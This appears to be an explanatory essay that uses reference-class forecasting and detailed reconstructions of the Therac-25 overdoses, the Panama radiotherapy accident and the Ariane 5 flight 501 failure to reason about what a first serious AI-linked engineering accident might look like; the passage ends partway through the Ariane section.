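# Fatal and destructive control-software failures as a guide to the first serious AI accident

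## The forecasting question and the terms it needs

Control software is software that commands a physical process or reports the state of that process to the people commanding it. It sets the dose in a radiotherapy machine, moves the tail surfaces of an airliner and supplies the data on the screens in a power company's control room. It usually makes these processes safer, but since the 1980s it has also contributed to accidents that killed patients and airline passengers, destroyed a rocket and left tens of millions of people without electricity. Investigators have examined several of those accidents in great detail.

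Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect the same machinery in three ways. A language model can write the code that runs a pump or a brake (AI-written code). A trained model can issue the commands itself, as in a self-driving car (an AI controller). Or a model can work through a long task on its own, logging into systems and changing settings (an AI agent). An *AI-linked engineering disaster* is an accident that kills people or destroys property and would not have happened without one of these three. The forecasting question is how large the first serious one will be and what it will look like.

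The answer depends partly on what counts as AI. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, describes a public database of AI failures in which incident number 3 is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. By that standard, a very large AI accident has already happened. But the flight-control software in those crashes was conventional code, not trained on data, so under the definition above the crashes are evidence for the forecast rather than an example of the kind of accident being forecast.

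### Forecasting from a class of past events

One way to forecast such an accident is to imagine a plant, a model and a mistake, then trace the consequences. Psychologists call this the inside view, and it tends to err in a predictable direction. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' written guesses of how long the job would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He said about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later.

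The expert's second answer came from the *outside view*, or reference-class forecasting. A *reference class* is a set of past events similar enough to a future event that a forecaster can use their frequency and size to predict it. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in that class. Among the curriculum teams, the base rate of giving up was 40%.

Flyvbjerg, who brought the method to large construction projects, breaks it into three steps. Suppose planners estimate that a new road will cost £100 million. First, they gather past projects that are similar enough to compare and numerous enough for statistics. Flyvbjerg's class contained 172 completed roads. Second, they work out how far those projects overran their budgets. Half overran by no more than 15%, and 80% overran by no more than 32%. Third, they place the new road in that distribution. They need a budget of £115 million for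 an even chance of staying within it, and £132 million for an 80% chance. They may depart from those figures only if they have evidence that their road is different. They don't have to predict what will cause an overrun, such as a strike or a patch of soft ground.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found that most comparisons with conventional estimates favoured the method. But one of those comparisons found an advantage only where the past projects closely resembled the new one, and a long study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement.

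### The choice of class

The main weakness is in the first step, because the forecaster chooses the class. In 2005, for example, the planners of Edinburgh's tram classed it as "standard civil engineering", a category whose data came from just three road schemes. The UK government had by then published figures for 46 rail projects, which showed that a budget needed an extra 57% for an 80% chance of staying within it, and 68% for a 90% chance. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the planners instead started at 44%, the recommended figure for their road category, and cut it to 24% on the ground that they were managing the risks well. By the final business case of 2007 they had settled on 15% of construction cost, which they presented as enough for 90% certainty.

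The Edinburgh tram overran its budget by 52% in real terms. The public inquiry's best estimate of the total cost was £835.7 million, against an initial budget of £545 million, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*. The finished line was also shorter than the city had planned.

That was an ordinary result for a rail project, a little worse than the class midpoint of 40% and inside the 80% mark. One tram project cannot prove that rail was the right class, and Flyvbjerg is not a neutral judge, since he helped compile the rail figures. Still, the planners made two separate mistakes, first in choosing the class and then in adjusting the number. Flyvbjerg and Budzier advise suspicion of any adjustment that lacks objective evidence. The same advice applies to adjustments for AI, in either direction.

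The underlying difficulty is that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Relying on judgement instead of past frequencies does not avoid it, since subjective probabilities, as Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, suffer from a version of the same problem. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used different classes, and different ways of combining them, to estimate the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

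Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that extinction has no usable reference class, and that in practice analysts always choose a class by intuition. They treat the problem as a matter of degree, on a spectrum that runs from coin tosses, through car accidents, where an insurer's estimate might shift by 20% or so with the choice of data, to extinction. An engineering accident involving AI probably falls in the middle, since the machines and the ways they hurt people are familiar even if the source of the fault is new. Estimators of fusion power plants face a similar problem. Cantarelli and colleagues report that, because nobody has built such a plant, estimators have to borrow a class from other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

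No procedure fully removes the forecaster's discretion. But a forecaster can define the terms and the rules for including cases before counting any, so that readers who would have drawn the boundary elsewhere can see how their choice would change the count.

### Faults, failures and barriers

A *fault* is a defect in code, design or specification. A *failure* occurs when the system behaves wrongly because of a fault. A fault can exist for years before it causes a failure. A *latent fault* is one already in service that has no effect until particular conditions trigger it. The definition of a fault includes specification because a program can do exactly what its designers wrote down and still fail. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell count it as a failure in *Dependability and its Threats* when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

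A *race condition* is a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of operations that run at the same time. For example, a couple with £100 in a joint account might each request £80 from different cash machines at the same instant. If both machines check the balance before either records a withdrawal, both will approve the request and the bank will pay out £160. If the requests came a minute apart, the second machine would refuse. Testers easily miss these faults because they can repeat the same steps many times at a slightly different pace and see nothing wrong.

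An *interlock* is a mechanism, in hardware or software, that blocks a dangerous action unless specified conditions hold. For example, a US safety standard, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes in *Microwave Ovens*, requires every microwave oven to have two independent interlocks that cut off the microwaves as soon as someone opens the door. This is a simple example of *defence in depth*, the use of several independent barriers so that no single failure leads to harm.

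The barriers have to be independent, and sometimes they only appear to be. *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, an FDA notice to manufacturers, describes an oven in which one bare connector slipped off its terminal, touched the next one and welded itself there. This bypassed all the safety interlocks, so the oven could run with its door open. It is an example of a *common-mode failure*, in which several supposedly independent units fail at once because they share a fault. Software is especially prone to such failures because two computers running identical code share every defect in that code.

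In a *system accident*, the harm comes from the interaction of parts, people and organisations, and there may be no broken part. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study by the US National Research Council, gives an example from Afghanistan. A US soldier entered the coordinates for an air strike into a satellite-navigation receiver, noticed that the battery was low, changed it and pressed "Fire". The battery change had reset the stored coordinates to the receiver's own position, and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers. The receiver had worked as designed, and the soldier had acted sensibly.

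### What counts, and how bad it was

The class includes only accidents. It excludes the computer virus that hit radiotherapy machines in Merseyside, England, in 2005, but it would include a programming mistake that gave a patient a fatal dose on one of those machines. Attackers pick their targets and adapt to defences, so how often they succeed is weak evidence of how often accidents happen.

The accident must also have killed someone or physically destroyed something. Financial loss alone is not enough, so the computer worm Code Red is excluded even though it did an estimated $2.75 billion of damage worldwide. Near misses don't count either. In September 2004, for example, a countdown timer in the software of a Los Angeles air traffic control centre reached zero and shut the system down, which cut off voice contact between controllers and aircraft. Planes came too close to each other at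 least five times, but none collided. McGregor's database also includes events that "very nearly caused" harm, so its totals are not comparable with a count of accidents.

Finally, software must have been a necessary contributor, meaning that the accident would not have happened if the software had done its job. It need not have been the only cause. Requiring that would leave almost nothing to count, because "software is rarely the sole cause", in the National Research Council's words. The definition includes cases where the software failed as a safeguard but did not create the danger. For example, the Council judged that a correctly configured low-altitude warning system on the ground would almost certainly have prevented the 1997 crash of a Korean Air 747 on Guam, which killed more than 200 people.

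These accidents fall into three tiers of severity: at least 1 death, at least 10 and at least 100. The tiers nest, so a crash that kills 150 people counts in all three. Physical loss goes in a separate column, in dollars, because combining it with the death toll would mean putting a price on lives, and because some of the costliest failures hurt nobody.

Tiers are needed because an average would hide the worst cases. The important quantity is the *severity distribution*, the spread of death tolls or losses across the accidents in a class, including how often very large ones occur. Averages can hide extremes in construction costs too. Of 63 light-rail projects that Flyvbjerg and Budzier analysed, 6% had cost overruns of 143% or more, usually because several things had gone wrong together. The setting also limits how bad an accident can get. A faulty pacemaker harms one patient, though every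 unit sold may have the same flaw, while an airliner carries hundreds of people. The National Research Council said that accidents at plants handling hazardous materials could kill thousands, and that automation tends to make failures rarer but more severe.

As of 2007, however, the Council knew of no disaster on the scale of Bhopal or Chernobyl in which software had played a part. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, so a reference class that contains no such disaster is weak evidence that one cannot happen.

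### The four cases

The details here come from four of the few accidents that writers on software safety cite repeatedly. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Ariane 5, a European rocket, destroyed itself less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. In August 2003, a failed alarm system in an Ohio control room let a local disturbance grow into a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

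People usually choose these four failures because investigators documented them thoroughly and because they differ in kind. One harmed patients individually. The blackout spread across a power network, and the software there left the operators uninformed but issued no commands. The Ariane 5 failure killed nobody and is counted only in dollars.

Four accidents are far too few for a base rate; Flyvbjerg and Budzier want at least 20 to 30 past cases. The four are also a skewed sample, because they are famous partly for being so bad or so strange. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, separates a true reference class from an analogy, which needs fewer cases and less similarity. By that standard the four are analogies. They can show how a software fault turns into physical harm, but estimating how often such accidents happen and how bad they usually are requires a much wider count.

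## Reconstructing the Therac-25 radiation overdoses

In late 1982 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, released the computer-controlled Therac-25. Five hospitals in the United States and six in Canada installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987 these machines gave six patients massive overdoses.

The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). No official body had investigated the accidents, so the two researchers worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. The journalist Barbara Wade Rose reported in *Fatal Dose* (1994) that Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. AECL told Rose that the 1993 article was inaccurate in places and gave the company too little credit for a fast response, but declined to name any errors.

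### One machine, two beams

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. For tumours near the surface, the electrons went straight into the patient. The raw beam was too concentrated for living tissue, so magnets scanned it across the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the machine fired the beam at a target, which converted it into X-rays. The X-rays then passed through a flattener, a cone-shaped filter that evened out the dose.

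The flattener absorbed a lot of radiation, so X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode to deliver a useful dose. That current was safe only while the target and flattener were in the beam's path.

A turntable carried the equipment for each mode and rotated the right set into the beam. It also had a "field light" position, with a mirror that showed the operator where the beam would land. The beam was not supposed to come on there, so that position had no ion chamber, the sensor that measures the dose. Three small switches reported the turntable's position to the computer. The patient's safety depended on the beam current matching that position.

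AECL's Therac-6 and Therac-20 were older machines with a computer added for convenience. They could run without the computer and kept their hardware safety devices. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this safety work and decided not to duplicate all the hardware devices.

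Leveson and Turner found that one programmer had written the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code from 1972, and had left very little documentation. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

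### The first four overdoses

On 3 June 1985, in Marietta, Georgia, a 61-year-old woman felt a red-hot sensation during treatment on a Therac-25. She told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it, and three days later the company's engineers told him it could not. Within weeks the patient had a burn on her chest and a matching one on her back, where the beam had left her body. The physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, compared with about 200 rads in a typical single treatment.

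In Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July, the machine stopped after five seconds with the message "H-tilt" and a reading of no dose. It had gone into a "treatment pause", which let the operator continue by pressing the P key. The operator did so four times, and each time the display showed no dose. The patient came back three days later with a burning, swollen hip.

AECL could not reproduce the problem. Its engineers suspected one of the turntable switches and changed the design so that a single faulty switch could no longer make the computer misread the turntable's position. The company wrote to US hospitals asking them to check the turntable by eye, without mentioning that a patient had been hurt. In September it announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. It also told the FDA that it could not be certain what had caused the accident. When Canada's radiation regulator asked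 for dose faults to stop treatment completely, AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press P, from five to three. The regulator and the Hamilton clinic also wanted an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not fit one.

The third overdose happened in December 1985 in Yakima, Washington, on a machine with the new switch design. A woman developed red stripes on her hip. The staff considered chemotherapy as the cause, and then her heating pad, which they X-rayed to compare its wires with the stripes. They doubted that the machine was responsible, partly because AECL had claimed a 100,000-fold improvement. AECL answered their enquiry with two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although the Hamilton accident had happened seven months earlier.

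More is known about the fourth case. In Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, an experienced operator was preparing a man for an electron treatment of 180 rads. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed the "x" to "e" and pressed return to move through the remaining fields. The screen showed "verified" and then "beam ready". When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

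The manual did not explain the message. A sheet attached to the machine described it as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified could mean too high or too low a dose. AECL had expected such messages to be used only inside the company, according to *Medical Devices*, an appendix in a later book by Leveson. The display showed that only 6 of 202 units had been delivered, so the operator pressed P to proceed. Pauses were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator had learned in training that an overdose was virtually impossible.

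The operator could not see or hear the patient, because the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting off the table when the beam came on again. He reached the door and pounded on it.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54. They told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalls them adding that AECL knew of no overexposures. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April.

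### The editing fault at Tyler

Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, a man with skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and the man said he felt fire on the side of his face. Hager took the machine out of service. The operator remembered which keys she had pressed, and the two of them repeated the sequence until they could produce the message. It appeared only when they typed quickly, and Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

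Speed mattered because several parts of the program, called tasks, ran at the same time and communicated by reading and changing the same variables. Leveson and Turner, working from AECL's own description, reconstruct the sequence roughly as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" and moved to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stored the code for X-ray mode in a two-byte variable and set a flag meaning that data entry was complete.
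2. The data-entry routine read one of the two bytes, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The keyboard task updated the variable, and the screen showed electron mode.
4. Another task read the other byte and moved the turntable to the electron position.
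5. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets, found the completion flag set and passed control to the next phase. It never looked up the settings for electrons.

The beam now had the settings for X-rays while the turntable was in position for electrons, with no target or flattener in the beam's path. The software apparently had no check that would have caught the mismatch. The intense beam saturated the ion chambers, which gave a low reading, so the operator saw only 6 units. Simulations of the March accident gave a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across.

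The programmer had tried to allow for corrections by having a delay routine check for edits while the magnets were being set. The routine ran several times during this period, but it checked only while a certain flag was on, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run, so it missed any later edit. The completion flag, which was set when the cursor reached the command line, was also flawed because it stayed set if the cursor moved away again.

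This was a race condition that had long been latent. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients in two years before the first accident. AECL's quality manager also testified that a "cursor up" problem had appeared at Marietta and one other clinic in 1985, and that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Nobody can now tell whether it was the same fault.

On 15 April AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and on 2 May it declared the machine defective. Hospitals kept using the Therac-25 while the FDA and AECL spent the rest of the year arguing over a plan to correct it.

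### The rollover fault at Yakima

On 17 January 1987 a man came to the Yakima hospital to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator put the turntable in the field-light position to check the aim, then gave the "set" command to return it to the treatment position. When the operator turned on the beam, the console showed no dose, and the machine paused after five or six seconds. The operator pressed P, and the machine paused again. The patient reported a burning feeling in his chest.

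The cause was a different fault. Before a treatment, a setup routine ran several hundred times until the machine was ready, adding 1 to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Another task checked the turntable unless Class3 was zero.

Class3 occupied a single byte, which has eight binary digits and can hold values only up to 255. Its value rose by 1 on each pass, from 1 on pass 1 to 255, or 11111111 in binary, on pass 255. Pass 256 added another 1, making 256, which takes nine binary digits (100000000). The byte kept only the last eight, so Class3 became 0 and the program skipped the check. On pass 257 the value was 1 again, so a setup of 600 passes would have skipped the check twice, on passes 256 and 512.

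The software skipped its check of the turntable's position on 1 pass in 256. The computer started its tasks every tenth of a second, so if each pass took one such cycle, the check was briefly skipped about every 26 seconds. At Yakima the operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments. The software did not detect that the turntable was still in the field-light position, and it turned on the full-energy beam with no target and no scanning. Only the steel mirror was in the beam's path, and it scattered the beam. AECL estimated that each of the two attempts delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads.

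A simple repair made the program set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass instead of adding 1 to it.

Rose also attributes the Hamilton accident and the first Yakima accident to this fault. An FDA official thought it was the probable cause at Hamilton, but Leveson and Turner think nobody can determine which software errors caused any of the three 1985 accidents.

### What the older hardware had hidden

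After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same problem. The machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then worked normally for months. Leveson and Turner describe how he traced these failures to the students' unusual ways of correcting their typing, and then to the fault that had killed patients in Tyler. AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality manager knowing.

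The Therac-20 had the same coding error that killed patients on the Therac-25, but its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error only blew fuses. By preventing injuries, the circuits also hid the error, which went unrecognised until it had injured people on the Therac-25.

In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25, a restriction that was to last until August. At a meeting in Toronto in March, the hospitals' physicists insisted on a hardware safeguard regardless of any software changes AECL made. AECL issued its final correction plan on 21 July. The plan included a circuit that cut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, independently of the software, and a separate sensor for the turntable. After any dose fault, the operator would have to re-enter the whole treatment.

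After AECL installed the changes at Yakima, the hospital's physicist and a company representative tried to cause an accident. Rose reports that they disconnected the safety devices one by one, reactivated the up-arrow key and reloaded the old software. The new beam monitor still shut the machine down. Other work took much longer. AECL planned to finish adding more hardware interlocks by mid-1989 and to keep updating the software into late 1989 or early 1990. The Tyler hospital returned its machine for a refund.

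An independent interlock would probably have prevented the worst injuries, but Leveson and Turner also blame AECL's weak software practices, its overconfidence in unrealistic risk assessments and its failure to follow up on reports. They think Still's first telephone call should have led to a thorough investigation, which could have come before the other five overdoses.

### How many patients died

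Published death tolls vary. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie counts two deaths, the National Research Council gives more than five, and some websites report all six overdoses as fatal. The table follows Leveson and Turner, with Rose as the source for the Marietta patient's later death.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm; died in a road accident in 1990 |
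| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer that November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler | From over 4,000 to 25,000 in reconstructions | Died of the overdose on 1 May |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications from the overdose; already had terminal cancer |

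The case-by-case record supports three deaths and no more. Two are beyond dispute. The third patient was already dying, and his family argued in a lawsuit that the overdose had shortened his life. Each death came from a separate accident, so in a count by severity all three accidents belong only in the lowest tier, for those with at least one death.

### The rules that followed

In the mid-1980s, US law required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries from medical devices, even though hospitals were usually the first to see them. The FDA apparently did not hear of the Marietta accident until after those in Tyler. In 1989 the head of the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, told Congress he was concerned about the reporting rules. A study by his office had found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment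 malfunctions in hospitals. A 1990 amendment required health-care facilities to report incidents too.

The software had also reached patients with little outside scrutiny. AECL could sell the Therac-25 after showing only that the machine was about as safe and effective as one already on the market. After the accidents, Rose writes, the FDA began to require documentation of the software in new devices so that outsiders could look for flaws. The International Electrotechnical Commission was preparing software safety standards for medical equipment, partly in response to the Therac-25. Some in the industry complained that the paperwork made them less competitive.

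Three decades after the accidents, Leveson (2017) judged the results poor in *The Therac-25*. She praised the FDA's original response but called its later follow-through weak because it emphasized reporting accidents more than preventing them. She wrote that nearly all standards concentrated on whether software met its written requirements, although almost all software-related accidents came from flaws in those requirements. She also reported that manufacturers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software and that similar radiation overdoses were still occurring. Her article gives no accident rates, so we can't tell from it whether such accidents had become rarer.

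### Panama, 2000–2001

The worst of the later cases described here happened at Panama's National Oncology Institute. The problem was in a planning program from a US company, Multidata, which calculated how long to leave the beam on. The FDA found no sign of a malfunction in the cobalt machine that delivered the radiation, which was made by Theratronics, the successor to AECL's medical division. The planning program was separate from the machine and neither commanded it nor reported its state, so it counts as control software only under a broad definition. But the staff relied on its treatment times without checking them.

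Radiotherapists place metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue. The program accepted up to four blocks, entered one at a time, but one of the institute's doctors wanted five. In August 2000 the physicists got around the limit by tracing all the blocks as though they were one, with one loop along the inner edges and another along the outer edges. They also used this method for treatments with four blocks. The calculated treatment time was about right if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice as long as it should have been if they ran in the same direction. One plan gave 1.01 minutes instead of 0.50.

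The program gave no warning of a wrong entry and, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), drew the same diagram for it as for a correct one. Borrás, who worked on the investigation for the Pan American Health Organization, places more responsibility on the physicists in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006), arguing that they should have noticed the odd shape of the plotted dose curves. The investigation identified 56 patients whose blocks the physicists had traced as one. For half of them, the loops happened to run in the same direction, and those 28 patients received on average 65% more radiation than prescribed.

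Doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in November 2000 and asked the physicists to review the plans. The physicists found nothing wrong, because they checked only that figures had been copied correctly from the computer, not that the figures themselves were right. In February 2001 outside auditors tested the planning program and found its doses accurate to within about 2%, but nobody had told them about the new way of entering blocks, so they didn't test it. The physicists identified the error in March.

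When the IAEA team arrived in May, eight of the 28 patients had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. Borrás followed the others until August 2005, when 23 of the 28 had died, at least 18 from the effects of radiation. That is six times as many radiation deaths as the Therac-25 caused. A hand calculation would have exposed the error.

The Panama accident is strong evidence that neither this hospital nor this supplier had learned the lesson. Fifteen years after Tyler, a program could still accept an entry its makers had not intended and return a dangerous result without a warning, and there was no independent check of that result before patients were treated. The accident is weaker evidence about radiotherapy in general, because the institute was treating patients from six in the morning until nine at night on a single machine and had not supplied the written quality procedures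 its regulator had been requesting since 1997.

The FDA advised hospitals to verify treatment plans by hand calculation or measurement. In *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reminded its licensees to make sure that planning systems gave the prescribed dose, but it imposed no new requirements. In May 2003 the FDA issued an injunction that stopped Multidata from making and distributing radiotherapy devices in the United States. In November 2004 a court in Panama sentenced two of the institute's physicists to four years in prison, and they appealed.

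## Reconstructing the loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

Like the Therac-25, the Ariane 5 rocket ran software reused from an older machine, where it had done no harm. The software contained a fault that the flight path of the older rocket, Ariane 4, never triggered.

The European Space Agency (ESA) launched the first Ariane 5 from Kourou, French Guiana, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried four scientific satellites, called Cluster, and no crew, and it flew for about half a minute. ESA and the French space agency, CNES, which managed the programme, appointed the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, an independent board of nine led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), appeared five weeks after it began work. The report's account of the technical causes is unusually well supported, because search teams recovered both guidance units from the swamp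 with their memories readable, and simulations using the flight's real trajectory reproduced the failure.

### From ignition to break-up

Ariane 5 steered by swivelling the nozzles of its main engine and its two solid-fuel boosters. An inertial reference unit, which combined gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer, measured the rocket's orientation and motion. The main on-board computer used those measurements to set the nozzles. The rocket carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

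The times below combine the board's findings with those in ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), a notice from two days after the launch.

| Seconds after main-engine ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The inertial units enter flight mode, and an alignment routine begins its last 50 seconds |
| 7.5 | The boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The backup inertial unit shuts down |
| About 0.05 later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
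| 37 | The booster nozzles swing to their limits, and the main engine's nozzle follows |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and its self-destruct system fires |
| 47 | The alignment routine would have stopped |

As the active unit failed, it sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data, calculated that the rocket had swung far off its heading, and ordered a large correction, although the rocket was on course. The rocket was travelling at 857 km/h, and the correction turned it more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. The force tore the boosters from the central stage, which triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

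### A routine with no purpose in flight

The alignment routine was part of the launch preparations. It used gravity to find which way was down and the Earth's rotation to find which way was north. Both calculations assumed that the rocket was standing still, so their results were meaningless after lift-off.

Ariane 4's designers had nevertheless let the routine run for about 40 seconds of flight. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could then restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more, and so could still use a short launch window. The routine ran for that long because the ground equipment needed 50 seconds to take back full control. The feature proved useful once, in 1989.

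Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it for "commonality", and the board presumed this was because engineers were reluctant to alter software that worked. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, a study of five accidents, Leveson calls that reluctance well founded because changes often introduce errors, but she points out that running unneeded code is also risky. She also asks whether Ariane 4 should have had the feature at all, a question the board did not take up.

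### The overflow

The routine produced a number called BH, for horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was. BH depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

The board did not publish the values of BH, but its other figures allow a rough illustration. The overflow came about 29 seconds after lift-off, so if BH had risen steadily from zero, it was gaining about 1,120 a second. Horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4, so BH would have gained about 224 a second on the older rocket. By the time the routine stopped, 40 seconds into the flight, BH would have reached roughly 9,000 on Ariane 4, little more than a quarter of the limit, and about 45,000 on Ariane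 5. BH surely grew less steadily than this, but the illustration shows how the same line of code could be safe on Ariane 4 and bound to fail on Ariane 5.

The Therac-25's one-byte counter had rolled over to zero without any sign of trouble. Ariane's processor detected the impossible conversion and raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an instruction, but the program had no code to handle an exception at that point.

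The programmers had known that conversions could fail like this. They had examined every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a variable takes extra instructions, and the project aimed to use no more than 80% of the processor's capacity. They protected four variables and left three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those three within range.

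For BH, that reasoning held on Ariane 4's trajectory. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against any trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Leveson calls this a "very strange decision", and the board did not explain it. The source code also did not record why BH had no protection. De Florio (2016), in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*, regards this loss of information as a hazard in itself, because engineers who reuse a program cannot easily check an assumption hidden in it.

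Leveson blames the poor analysis behind the choice of what to check, not the workload target. Spacecraft computers are always short of capacity, so somebody has to make that choice.

### Why the second unit gave no protection

The exception led to the loss of the flight only because of the rule for handling exceptions, since nothing depended on the alignment after liftoff. The specification required a unit that detected any exception to report a failure, store the details and shut down its processor. The unit could not restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation would have been too difficult.

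This rule suited random hardware breakdowns. If each unit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 1,000,000. Shutting down a doubtful unit would add little risk because its partner would almost certainly be sound.

Units that share a design fault do not fail independently. Both units ran the same program and sensed the same motion, so a flight path that pushed BH past 32,767 in one would do so in the other. The chance of losing both was therefore practically the same as the chance of losing one, and adding more copies would have made no difference. On flight 501 the backup stopped first, so the main computer had nothing to switch to when the active unit failed. This was a common-mode failure, and the board noted that the shutdown rule had switched off two healthy units. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance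 Protocols* (2016) classes the system as a fault-tolerant design built around the wrong kind of fault.

Separately written software for each unit might have helped, though less than one would expect. Leveson cites experiments, including her own work with John Knight, in which programs written by independent teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. This problem may be worse when one AI model writes many programs. Leveson also describes a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions.

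### What 57 good flights were worth

The aviation journalist Tim Furniss reported that the inertial system had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. But the alignment routine had run for only about 40 seconds of each flight, or 38 minutes in all, and always on trajectories that could not make BH overflow.

Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, examine the use of past service as evidence of safety. Even including flights after 1996, they credit the system with only 116 Ariane 4 missions of an hour each, far short of the 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure that an international standard requires for its lowest safety level. They conclude that a longer record would not have made the argument valid, because the environment had changed.

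Leveson goes further and calls all earlier experience irrelevant to safety once the environment changes. That seems too strong for the system as a whole, since flight control on Ariane 5 worked normally until the inertial units stopped. But the Ariane 4 flights could not show which parts of the reused software depended on Ariane 4's trajectory.

NASA also lost a spacecraft through reusing software. In 1999 its Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low into the Martian atmosphere. The software's developers said they had adapted it from an earlier Mars mission and put in a new thruster equation. The old equation included a factor of 4.45 to convert imperial units to metric, but no comment in the code clearly identified the factor, and they overlooked it.

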